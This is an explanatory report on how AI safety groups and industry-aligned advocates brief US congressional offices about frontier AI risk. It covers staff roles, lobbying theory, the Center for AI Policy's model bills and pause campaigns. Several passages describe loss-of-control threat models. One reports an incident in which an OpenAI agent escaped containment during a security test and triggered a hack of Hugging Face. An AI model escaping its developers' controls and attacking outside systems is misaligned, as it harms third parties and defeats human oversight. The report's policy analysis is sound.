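# What AI safety groups and industry-aligned advocates tell congressional offices about frontier AI risk

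## How outside groups reach a congressional office

Since 2023, advocacy groups, trade associations and companies have competed to shape what members of the US Congress and their staff believe about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bills often define these models by how much computation developers used to train them. Safety groups are advocacy organisations that ask Congress for rules aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning mass death or comparable damage. Such damage could come from misuse, such as someone making a bioweapon with a model's help, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Industry-aligned advocates oppose these rules or try to narrow them. They include trade associations, the policy teams of companies and venture capital firms,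 and allied campaign groups.

Much of the dispute is about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Under floor preemption, Congress would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. The rest of the dispute is partly about people and their motives. Opponents of the safety groups often tie them to effective altruism (EA) and call them "doomers", a usually hostile label for people who think AI may destroy or disempower humanity. EA is a philanthropic movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and part of it prioritizes reducing risks to human survival. Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that restraint does more harm than good.

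Lobbyists who had focused on the White House for more than a year said in March 2026 that they would turn more to Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). The Trump administration had just unveiled an AI framework, and it was up to lawmakers to implement or block it.

### The organisations and their legal forms

The rules for non-profit advocates depend on their category under US tax law. A charity, or 501(c)(3) organisation, may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates, but its donors can deduct their gifts. Donors to a 501(c)(4) group get no deduction, but the group may lobby without those limits. Trade associations, which fall under 501(c)(6), collect dues from member companies and speak for all of them, so no single company has to put its name to an unpopular position. Companies and investment firms lobby through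 their own employees and lobbying firms they hire.

The Center for AI Policy, which four volunteers launched in June 2023, was a 501(c)(4) group that asked Congress for binding safety law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which former Oklahoma congressman Brad Carson helped found, seeks rules on both catastrophic risk and nearer-term harms. Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation under Sneha Revanur and campaigns for state and federal AI legislation. The Center for AI Safety is a research charity with a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Among industry-aligned advocates, NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta. The Software Alliance represents business software firms, and its members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and lobbies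 in its own name.

### Who handles AI in an office

A House member may employ up to 18 full-time staff, divided between Washington and the district. A legislative assistant usually handles AI along with other subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), an analysis of 1,377 job advertisements from members' personal offices, found that legislative assistants handle between one and nine issues each. They draft bills and amendments, write memos and floor statements, answer constituent mail and meet advocacy groups. Many of the advertisements asked for two years of congressional experience or less. The legislative director supervises the legislative team, briefs the member on all policy matters and ranks below the chief of staff. Some offices, mostly in the Senate, also employ a counsel, who has a law degree and covers three to nine policy areas.

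Committees have their own staffs. A bill normally needs a committee's approval before it reaches the floor, and committee counsel negotiate its text, so advocates with a specific bill in mind have good reason to approach them. Committee staff are also more senior than staff in members' offices. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put median House pay for 2024, in 2025 dollars, at $78,605 for a legislative assistant, $120,715 for a legislative director and $194,982 for a committee's chief counsel. Staff experience seems to affect what an office can get done. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) examined House staffing from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs and the most junior members.

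A fellow's influence may not match their place in this hierarchy. Fellows join an office for a limited time, sometimes paid by an outside funder, and one with technical training may be the only person there who has studied AI. Akash and hath point out in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that a fellow or even an intern can have real influence if the legislative director trusts them as the office's expert.

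One account is a dialogue about 50 to 70 meetings that Akash, then working with the Center for AI Safety, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He found staff eager to learn but very short of time. They asked him what a large language model was and how many companies built frontier AI. Some staffers received more thorough instruction that summer. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) recorded 28 at a three-day university workshop. But Congress has 535 voting members, and most offices learned mainly from whoever asked for a meeting.

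### From the request to the member's decision

Outside groups usually request a meeting by email. Akash sent technology staff across Congress a short email that introduced his organisation in a line or two and mentioned the comments on AI accountability he was preparing for a federal agency. Many replied. He doubted that he would have got so many meetings on another subject.

Meetings take place in the member's office or by video. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, wrote in a 2025 fundraising appeal that his group met with most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter, for 30 minutes at a time. That is enough time for an introduction, one main point and some questions. Staff asked Akash about topics ranging from extinction to deepfakes, and about how the United States could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. He listed loss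 of control among other dangers but rarely made it his main point, which he later regretted.

Staff also asked whether he had draft legislation. He had none, and concluded that offices take an advocate more seriously when the idea is already in a form close to a bill. A commenter on the online copy of *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had tried AI policy work in Washington from 2018, wrote that staff get annoyed when a visitor brings an unfamiliar problem and expects them to come up with the solution.

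Green-Lowe reported that one of the most common questions from congressional offices was "What does group X think about your policy?" Most offices want to back a bill only if it has a good chance of passing, which depends on who supports and who opposes it. An advocate who can accurately report the views of a trade association or a civil rights group saves the staffer several phone calls.

Visitors leave a document with the office. Akash's group had written a response of more than 20 pages to the federal agency, which was far too long to hand out, and halfway through his trip he began carrying a one-page summary. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* presents a four-page briefing on AI safety that Torres prepared for congressional offices. It combines a statement on extinction risk, quotations from company executives, polling data and documented cases of AI misbehaviour. It also proposes a policy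 framework based on existing national security powers, which gives offices something to act on if the rest of the briefing alarms them.

After the visitor leaves, the assistant may write a memo or mention the meeting to the legislative director, and senior staff turn what they have gathered into a recommendation to the member. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes interviewed 18 senior staff about this process for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018). Offices generally log every call, letter and email from constituents in a database, sorted by subject and position. At weekly meetings, staff and the member go over the subjects constituents have raised most. A briefing on loss of control therefore competes for attention with calls about health care or immigration. If nobody has called the office about AI, the advocate's memo may be all it has on the subject.

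The member can respond by cosponsoring a bill, which means adding their name to a colleague's proposal. They can also offer an amendment, question a witness at a hearing or write to a company. More often, they say nothing. About 10 percent of the offices Akash visited were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central role in someone else's. In other offices, he met staff who found the danger believable and were glad somebody was working on it, but did not intend to work on it themselves. He thought most of his effect was to move AI risk slightly higher on a staffer's list of a hundred priorities. Even that may be an overestimate because, as he acknowledged, being polite to visitors is part of a staffer's job.

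### Lobbying as a legislative subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This pattern is well documented, but political scientists' two long-standing accounts of lobbying have trouble explaining it. In one, groups trade campaign money for votes, and in the other, they supply information that changes a legislator's mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists aim to help the legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time, staff and information to pursue them all. Lobbyists specialise, and they provide policy analysis, political intelligence (who will vote which way, which procedure will work) and labour to members who share their aims. Those members then do more of what they already wanted to do.

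Hall and Deardorff's formal model uses ideas from consumer theory. A legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between progress on one issue, *A*, and progress on all others. A budget line marks the combinations that the office has the resources to achieve, and the legislator picks the one that best fits their preferences. In this model the lobbyist moves the budget line and leaves the legislator's preferences unchanged, whereas in theories of exchange and persuasion the lobbyist works to change those preferences.

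Allies get the most help because they put more of the time it saves back into the advocate's issue. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI, and an advocate saves it 10 hours by writing a speech for the member. If the office keeps its priorities in proportion, as in the model, only one of those hours goes back into AI and the other nine go to issues such as farm policy and veterans. An office that already gave AI half its time would put five hours back. Advocates can keep more of the saved time on AI by offering help that the office can use only by working on the issue too, such as an amendment that the advocate and the legislative assistant develop together. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, because the more the office puts in, the more help it receives.

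The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will favour their strongest allies, especially productive ones such as committee leaders, avoid their enemies and seldom approach the undecided. It also explains why groups with no campaign money get meetings, since a member can use a good analysis whether or not its author can help with re-election. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, add that policymakers deliberately draw out such help. The staff who kept asking Akash for draft legislation were doing something similar.

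AI lobbying partly fits the theory. Akash thought his trip was valuable mostly because he found allies, and he counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to act on it. Industry lobbyists describe their work similarly. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story from 2024, Craig Albright of The Software Alliance called educating members "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said answering technical questions builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote.

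Yet both sides also spent much of their time on offices that had no view. Hall and Deardorff would not expect this, though they allow for persuasion under uncommon conditions, which plausibly include a technology that most staff had barely studied. If so, there should be fewer chances to persuade as members take positions, and the advantage should shift to whichever side can give allied offices more drafts, analysis and staff time.

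### What senior staff believe about constituents

Members and staff generally say they follow their constituents. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested how well senior staff know what constituents want. In August 2016 they invited the chief of staff and legislative director of every House and Senate office to take a confidential survey, and 101 people from 91 offices responded, a rate of 9.6 percent. Staff from Democratic offices made up 54 percent of respondents, compared with 43 percent of all chiefs of staff and legislative directors. More than 80 percent of respondents said constituents' opinions or communications were extremely or very important to their advice.

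Each respondent estimated what share of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies: background checks for gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion, which they took mainly from a national survey of about 50,000 people and adjusted statistically to each district and state. Respondents guessed poorly on all five. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic respondent underestimated support for repeal, while nearly every Republican overestimated it.

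Years of service made no difference to how accurately staff judged constituents' opinions, and close elections mostly made no difference either. Staff tended to project their own opinions onto constituents. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to unions and other mass-membership groups, made larger errors. So did staff whose members took a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned. These are correlations, and because most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, the influence of business cannot be separated from that of ideology.

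Two experiments in the survey provide more direct evidence about cause. In one, staff read a list of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year and reported only how many items applied. Half the lists included a group that had contributed to the member's campaign. The average count rose from 2.84 to 3.30 with that item included, which implies that about 45 percent of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor group. The estimate has a large standard error (27 percentage points), and gaining a new perspective is a weaker effect than a changed vote.

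In the other experiment, staff imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 percent of staff considered them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent when they came from ordinary constituents and 29 percent when they came from members of a non-profit citizens' group. Each version went to between 17 and 36 people, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

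The sample is small, the survey predates the debate on frontier AI, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues published a one-page erratum to the article in 2019. Still, the researchers chose prominent issues on which Congress had recently acted, so staff had ample opportunity to learn what voters thought. Few constituents write about loss of control, so staff have even less evidence of voters' views on it. The letter experiment also suggests that a company that can point to its workforce in the district has an advantage over safety groups that bring student volunteers or citizen petitions.

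### What lobbying disclosures show

The main public record of this activity comes from the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires lobbying firms and organisations that employ their own lobbyists to file quarterly reports once they pass certain thresholds. The reports give the amount of money to the nearest $10,000, the lobbyists' names, the issues and bills they worked on, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or a federal agency. The research group OpenSecrets used these reports to count 460 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times the number in 2022, and 462 in 2024, according to ABC News. Each organisation counts once, whether it is a bank with a question about lending software or a developer of frontier AI.

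Lobbying disclosure reports do not list the member's office or the staffer contacted, and lobbyists need not state which side of a bill they took. They also do not have to file the one-pagers they give to staff. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying, so a researcher who briefs staff occasionally may never appear in the reports. The law does not cover advertising, opinion articles or most appeals to the public. Non-profit groups and trade associations can generally keep their donors' names private.

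Election spending appears in a different set of records. *The Market for Political Influence*, an undated paper on lobbying data, reports that databases on lobbying, campaign contributions and government contracts use different identifiers, so researchers must match the names themselves. The public learns what advocates told an office largely from documents that the groups chose to publish and from the recollections of people who were in the room.

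## Telling staff directly about loss of control: the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy told congressional offices plainly that people could lose control of AI, and it asked Congress for binding law to prevent this. It published two versions of a model bill. Jason Green-Lowe's May 2025 fundraising appeal describes the group's arguments and lobbying in detail, but he was writing to persuade donors, so his claims about influence need checking.

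### The argument put to staff

Green-Lowe named three dangers. The first was bioweapons, since a terrorist might use AI to design a dangerous protein and then order the material from a laboratory that sells synthetic DNA. The second was an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes too fast for people to manage. The third was gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over jobs and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take back control. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), the web page that introduced its bill to congressional offices, replaces the intelligence explosion with a war caused by AI upsetting the international order. It also warns that AI could escape human oversight either gradually or suddenly.

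Many people in Congress doubted that loss of control was a realistic danger. Green-Lowe complained that two congressional reports on AI had mentioned existential risk only in footnotes dismissing it as unsupported by rigorous evidence. More evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office. The incident showed that an AI system can get past its developer's controls and do damage outside, but not that it could resist every attempt to stop it, as the worst scenarios require.

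Green-Lowe then argued that companies would not restrain themselves, because investors and rivals push every developer to release products quickly, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. He added that voluntary standards fail if even one developer refuses them or breaks its word. His example was OpenAI, which had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and, he wrote, broke that promise at no financial cost.

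Some developers hire outside evaluators even though no law requires it. Green-Lowe replied that these evaluators have little bargaining power, so companies often give them only a preview version of a model and too little time to test it. Brundage (2026), a multi-author paper on frontier AI auditing, supports part of this reply, concluding that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Some people inside the industry also describe a race. In September 2026 Common Dreams quoted Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, who said developers keep going because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. Still, the claim that some company will always break a costly promise is a prediction, and the OpenAI example cannot prove it.

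Green-Lowe then argued that only Congress could solve the problem, because no other body can overrule the largest companies with decisions that tend to last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Congress can override a state's law, and federal politicians can pressure a governor, as members of California's delegation did over SB 1047, a state bill on frontier AI safety. States also have less money. Green-Lowe pointed out that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million for all its work.

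By August 2026 three states had enacted frontier safety laws, and the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that an executive order had suggested companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release. Congress is therefore not the only body able to constrain developers. Green-Lowe's point about durability holds up better, since a later president could drop these reviews and Congress could still preempt the state laws.

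Staff also asked whether regulating American developers would let China get ahead. Green-Lowe first answered that the bill's security rules would make it harder for American technology to reach China. Because Chinese developers rely heavily on following American work, he expected the US lead to grow even if audits slowed American companies slightly.

His second answer concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If either country builds a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, both countries lose. He compared the chances of three propositions:

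- *A*: China is rational enough to avoid building misaligned superintelligence.
- *B*: a country that develops superintelligence recklessly will still get a system that shares its makers' values.
- *C*: China is so close behind that three extra weeks of American testing would let it take the lead.

If *A* is true, restraint serves American interests. Racing does so only if *B* and *C* are both true, which Green-Lowe considered much less likely than *A*. He gave no probabilities, and someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy would consider *B* far more likely. The argument also omits weaker systems, where a lead could still bring military or economic advantages. Three weeks also looks optimistic, since the group's own 2024 bill would have given the government 60 days to evaluate each permit application.

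### The model bill and its two versions

The group first posted its bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in March 2024. Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) noted that the bill corresponded to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. The group praised the plan but did not necessarily agree with all of its suggestions. When the group formally launched the bill in April, Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) supported it by arguing that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk.

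*RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger Zvi, explains that this version created a new federal agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers. Systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ computing operations started in the lowest tier, which carried no duties. Developers of medium-concern systems had to register their training plans, test for new capabilities every month, and stop training if a system scored 80 percent on any one of certain benchmarks. High-concern systems needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and deployment. The agency would later define a fourth tier of still more dangerous systems and write the rules for it.

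Three officials chosen at random would evaluate each permit application with help from private technical experts, and a developer could appeal a refusal. Developers of weather forecasting, fraud detection and other specialised systems could use a form of less than two pages. A developer who trained a high-concern system after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year and, during that time, suspend permits, seize model weights or halt AI development generally.

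Opponents attacked the bill immediately. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning that the government would block expression in advance. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, called it "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He singled out the agency's rulemaking powers. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue a new version after changing a single important threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent.

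Zvi took catastrophic risk seriously and supported most of the bill's main ideas, but agreed with Chilson that this provision should be removed. He also thought the threshold for medium-concern systems was too low and the agency had too much discretion, partly because it could weigh an applicant's reputation. Bills in Congress have since set higher thresholds. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the medium-concern threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

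In April 2025 the group released a second version, the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The act would exempt makers of AI with narrow uses and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Frontier developers would have to convince an independent auditor that their safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A small federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before granting a deployment permit. The announcement did not mention criminal penalties, which had been among the main provisions in 2024.

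Mandatory audits were supposed to strengthen the evaluators' weak bargaining position, because companies could not refuse them and auditors could raise concerns knowing that the government might block a release. The office would have special hiring powers to recruit people who could tell a good audit from a bad one. But it could still refuse a permit, so the objection about prior restraint applied to the second version too. Private auditing did not necessarily win over industry either. A bipartisan draft in 2026 also used private auditors, licensed by a federal centre, and set a $1 million penalty for each violation. Companies objected to its auditing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

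The 2025 bill had three other main parts:

- *Liability.* If a model's developer, the maker of an add-on and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, victims could recover the full damages from any of them. The federal government could sue over major security risks, and groups of people could sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe wanted companies to have a financial reason to act on dangers that regulators might never hear about.
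- *Hardware reporting.* Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and verify who their customers were. The government would then know who had enough computing power to build a frontier system.
- *Emergency powers.* The government could act at once if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping control. Green-Lowe had in mind crises lasting days or weeks. He thought slower ones would leave time for ordinary legislation, while the very fastest might be over before officials could respond.

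The bill went further on loss of control than Congress's other proposals. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and other senators introduced a bill in response to the danger that terrorists or foreign adversaries would misuse frontier AI, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office. Green-Lowe noted that the senators' bill had no provisions for AI systems with goals of their own.

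The group called its bill the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of survival, but did not expect offices to take all of it. It also offered three "bite-sized" policies and help with compromise bills, and was willing to leave its name off the result. An office that doubted the extinction argument could therefore still use the group's work on data-centre security or audits.

### Meetings, panels and demonstrations

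The group worked mainly through half-hour meetings with congressional staff, where its lobbyists explained catastrophic risk and introduced staff to technical experts, sympathetic companies and constituents. Its government relations team included former aides to one Republican and one Democratic House member. Green-Lowe wrote that many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, or had never heard the case made calmly and simply.

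The group held panels on subjects that congressional staff already handled, so that it could meet staff who would not have come to a briefing on extinction. Center for AI Policy lists briefings on elections, privacy, education, music and cybersecurity between February 2024 and March 2025. The education panel included an award-winning teacher, the director of an education start-up, a trade association's AI policy manager and a think-tank researcher. The organisers hoped that discussing any use of AI would lead to a discussion of its risks, but their main aim was to make new contacts. They also held happy hours where staffers could meet AI researchers, and published opinion articles that they hoped would make offices more willing to accept a meeting.

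On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy held an event in the Rayburn House Office Building where teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI tools to congressional staff. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. Two days later, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) reported that visitors had tried tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and "misrepresented drone deployments". The group's events page later described exhibits showing how AI can design bioweapons, seize control of armed drones and control humanoid robots.

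These descriptions differ noticeably. Designing a virus on a computer is much easier than making a working weapon, and taking over a drone is harder than misrepresenting where drones are. The press release also called the exhibitors leading AI research groups, although they came from university AI safety groups. Visitors could see that AI has dangerous uses, but not whether a system would escape its makers' control, because people operated the tools throughout.

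Congressional offices had asked Green-Lowe pointedly which part of the public his group represented, and he hoped to turn these student groups into a constituency. The network had grown to 25 colleges by May 2025. He wanted to add teachers, firefighters and social workers, and to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

### Testing the group's figures

In the appeal, Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. The number of meetings is hard to reconcile with his claim of quarterly meetings with most AI staff. The group had existed for just under two years, so it averaged 50 to 60 meetings a quarter. Congress has 535 voting members and, by his count, about 250 committees and subcommittees. Even if all the meetings had taken place in the final year, the rate would have been about 100 a quarter, or fewer than one for every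 five members. His claim could be true of a few dozen staffers who followed AI closely, but not of AI staff across Congress.

For comparison, Akash and hath describe one advocate who held 50 to 70 meetings in two months. But the Center for AI Policy's founding volunteers had no political experience, and most left soon after it hired its first professionals. The center didn't reach its full size of ten people until January 2025, and it had two lobbyists when Green-Lowe wrote the appeal.

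The number of meetings is a poor measure of influence. Green-Lowe observed that an office will often give even an unwelcome group a meeting with a junior aide, because refusing would cause more offence. Better evidence is his report that legislative directors and committee counsel met the group repeatedly and asked for its advice, and that three offices accepted its edits to bills they were drafting. The edits strengthened a proposed safety office, protected the financial independence of safety officials, or gave new powers to an agency able to use them. He did not name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on the low output of the 2023–2024 Congress. His explanation is plausible, but the bills might have failed in a busier Congress too.

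Some of his other claims are easier to check. Three offices quoted the group's endorsement in press releases, and the House science committee linked to its support for several bills. The Center for AI Policy was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which offered $5 million to develop customer checks for companies selling synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe found it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed it. The group had found a neglected bill and helped its sponsors, but the lack of other endorsements also shows how little organised support the issue had.

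### Whether to ask for a pause

Green-Lowe thought that a worldwide halt to research on superintelligence would protect people better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce one. He did not ask for a halt because he preferred making some progress on a more modest measure to making none. When his group raised a ban or pause, staff responded with "blank stares" and quickly ended the meeting. Proposing audits led to respectful interest, further meetings with more senior staff and invitations to edit bills.

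He still wanted the government to be able to order a pause. Officials who decided to stop development would need at least several months to prepare if they lacked a list of data centres and enough technical staff, and his bill would have started that work immediately. The 2024 version would also have let the president order a general halt in an emergency. Offices that heard only about audits might not have realised how much more the bill would allow the government to do.

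ControlAI, a non-profit that began its campaign in Britain, does ask for prohibition. It reports briefing more than 100 US members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on extinction risk and the need to ban superintelligence worldwide. It does not support moratoriums on data centres or other measures that it believes would leave that risk in place. The group had reached more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The published figures show that a group seeking a ban can get meetings, but not how many of those offices went on to support one.

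ControlAI has stronger results in Britain, where about half the lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), a favourable analysis of its work, credits a team of about three advisers with winning 125 signatures from politicians of several parties in 16 months. The statement they signed recognised the risk of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but it did not require them to endorse a ban. The British campaign is therefore good evidence that politicians will respond to a frank account of the danger, but much weaker evidence that they will accept a ban.

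The audiences also differed. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, described briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians and holding only eight further meetings with staff alone. A lawmaker can sign a statement on the spot, while congressional aides can only advise their member and have to consider which other groups would object.

PauseAI US sends volunteers to Congress as well as professional advocates. For the group's 2026 conference, *PauseCon US* invited applicants to train in Washington and then visit the offices of their own representative and senators. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by a participant, lists three requests: a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, public statements about extinction risk, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill already before Congress. The participant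 found the staff meetings hard to evaluate but "directionally positive", with useful questions and some signs of engagement. But the visitors were constituents, whom offices have reason to treat well, and they brought a modest request along with the ambitious one.

Politics also changed between the two sets of meetings. Green-Lowe was describing 2023 to early 2025, when, by his account, any binding duty on American developers was at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, Common Dreams reported. Staff who heard the same request in 2026 may have found it less strange, regardless of who made it.

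None of the groups compared the two approaches on similar offices, and all of them judged their own meetings. *Cheat Sheet*, a guide for volunteers who meet legislators, sensibly advises them to learn from reactions without treating a small sample as conclusive. The Center for AI Policy's experience is reasonable evidence that asking for a pause ended many conversations before 2025, but it is a poor argument for playing down the danger, since the group described the danger openly and still got repeat meetings. Akash's regret about his caution in 2023 is also evidence against playing it down.

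### An experiment with stories and expert information

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment that offers firmer evidence on the narrower question of whether legislators respond better to stories or to facts about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six randomly assigned messages and an invitation to a webinar that December.

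Some messages told a story, some gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Half the messages concerned economic and international competition, and half concerned ethics and social effects. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers registered their plan in advance and measured engagement by whether a legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

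Stories raised engagement by 30 percent relative to the control message, and expert information did about as well. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control message, about 130 would have responded to a story. The theme made no clear difference, and legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in competition. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more overall. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more likely to engage.

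This gives some support to the Center for AI Policy's panels and demonstrations, which made an abstract subject concrete. It also suggests that safety groups don't need to make every message about beating China. But a click shows only curiosity, and the experiment did not measure changes in belief or votes. None of the emails described AI escaping control or asked for a pause, and the researchers sent them a year before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue. State legislators also have fewer staff than members of Congress and face less professional lobbying. Party differences may have grown since then. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines that possibility with survey data from 129 state legislators in 44 states.

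### Loss of funding and closure

In 2024 the group could raise money faster than it could hire. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Keeping the team of ten cost about $1.6 million a year, and by May the group had roughly $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month.

Green-Lowe had asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several other funders for money without success. He wrote that none had given him a specific criticism of the group's work. By his account, some preferred other projects, some no longer considered politics a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding. The funders' reasons remain uncertain because this is only his side.

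One reader of the appeal, a government relations professional, suspected that press coverage of the movement's funders had made donors wary of paying for federal policy work. Another suggested that many large funders avoid groups that might slow AI development because they, or their friends, have investments in AI companies. The same reader acknowledged that Jaan Tallinn was a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and had funded the Center for AI Policy.

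The group closed in 2025. Green-Lowe had planned to give Congress a detailed proposal and contacts it trusted before a "warning shot", a disaster small enough for government to survive but large enough to change politics. He had never counted on passing the bill quickly. He believed safety advocates had wasted an earlier opportunity in spring 2023, when prominent warnings alarmed Congress but the movement had neither a concrete policy nor a lobbying network.

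The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was close to what he had in mind. Within days, a Democratic and a Republican House member proposed letting federal officials order the shutdown of dangerous models, a power similar to one in the group's bill. By September, lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals as concern grew that developers were losing control of frontier models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The Center for AI Policy had drafted its legislation for this kind of situation, but its lobbyists had been gone for about a year.

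## Coalitions and nearer harms: Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode share much of the Center for AI Policy's concern about frontier AI, but they usually start with a problem the congressional office already works on. A staffer who has never thought about loss of control may well handle bills on children's safety, fraud, jobs or competition with China. The two groups raise frontier risk alongside these issues, and they have tended to ask first for measures with wide support. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy, in which lobbyists help legislators pursue goals they already have.

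### Borrowing rules from other industries

Brad Carson and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023 and launched it publicly in March 2024. They wanted to rebut Silicon Valley's criticism that Washington doesn't know how to regulate tech products, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*. They argued that Congress already regulates other dangerous industries and could adapt those rules to AI.

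ARI proposed a board to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit public companies. It also wanted identity checks like those banks must run on their customers, to limit who could train AI on American cloud services. It took the idea of incident databases from cybersecurity, and it based a proposed AI Suppliers Group of democracies on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear exports. ARI also wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

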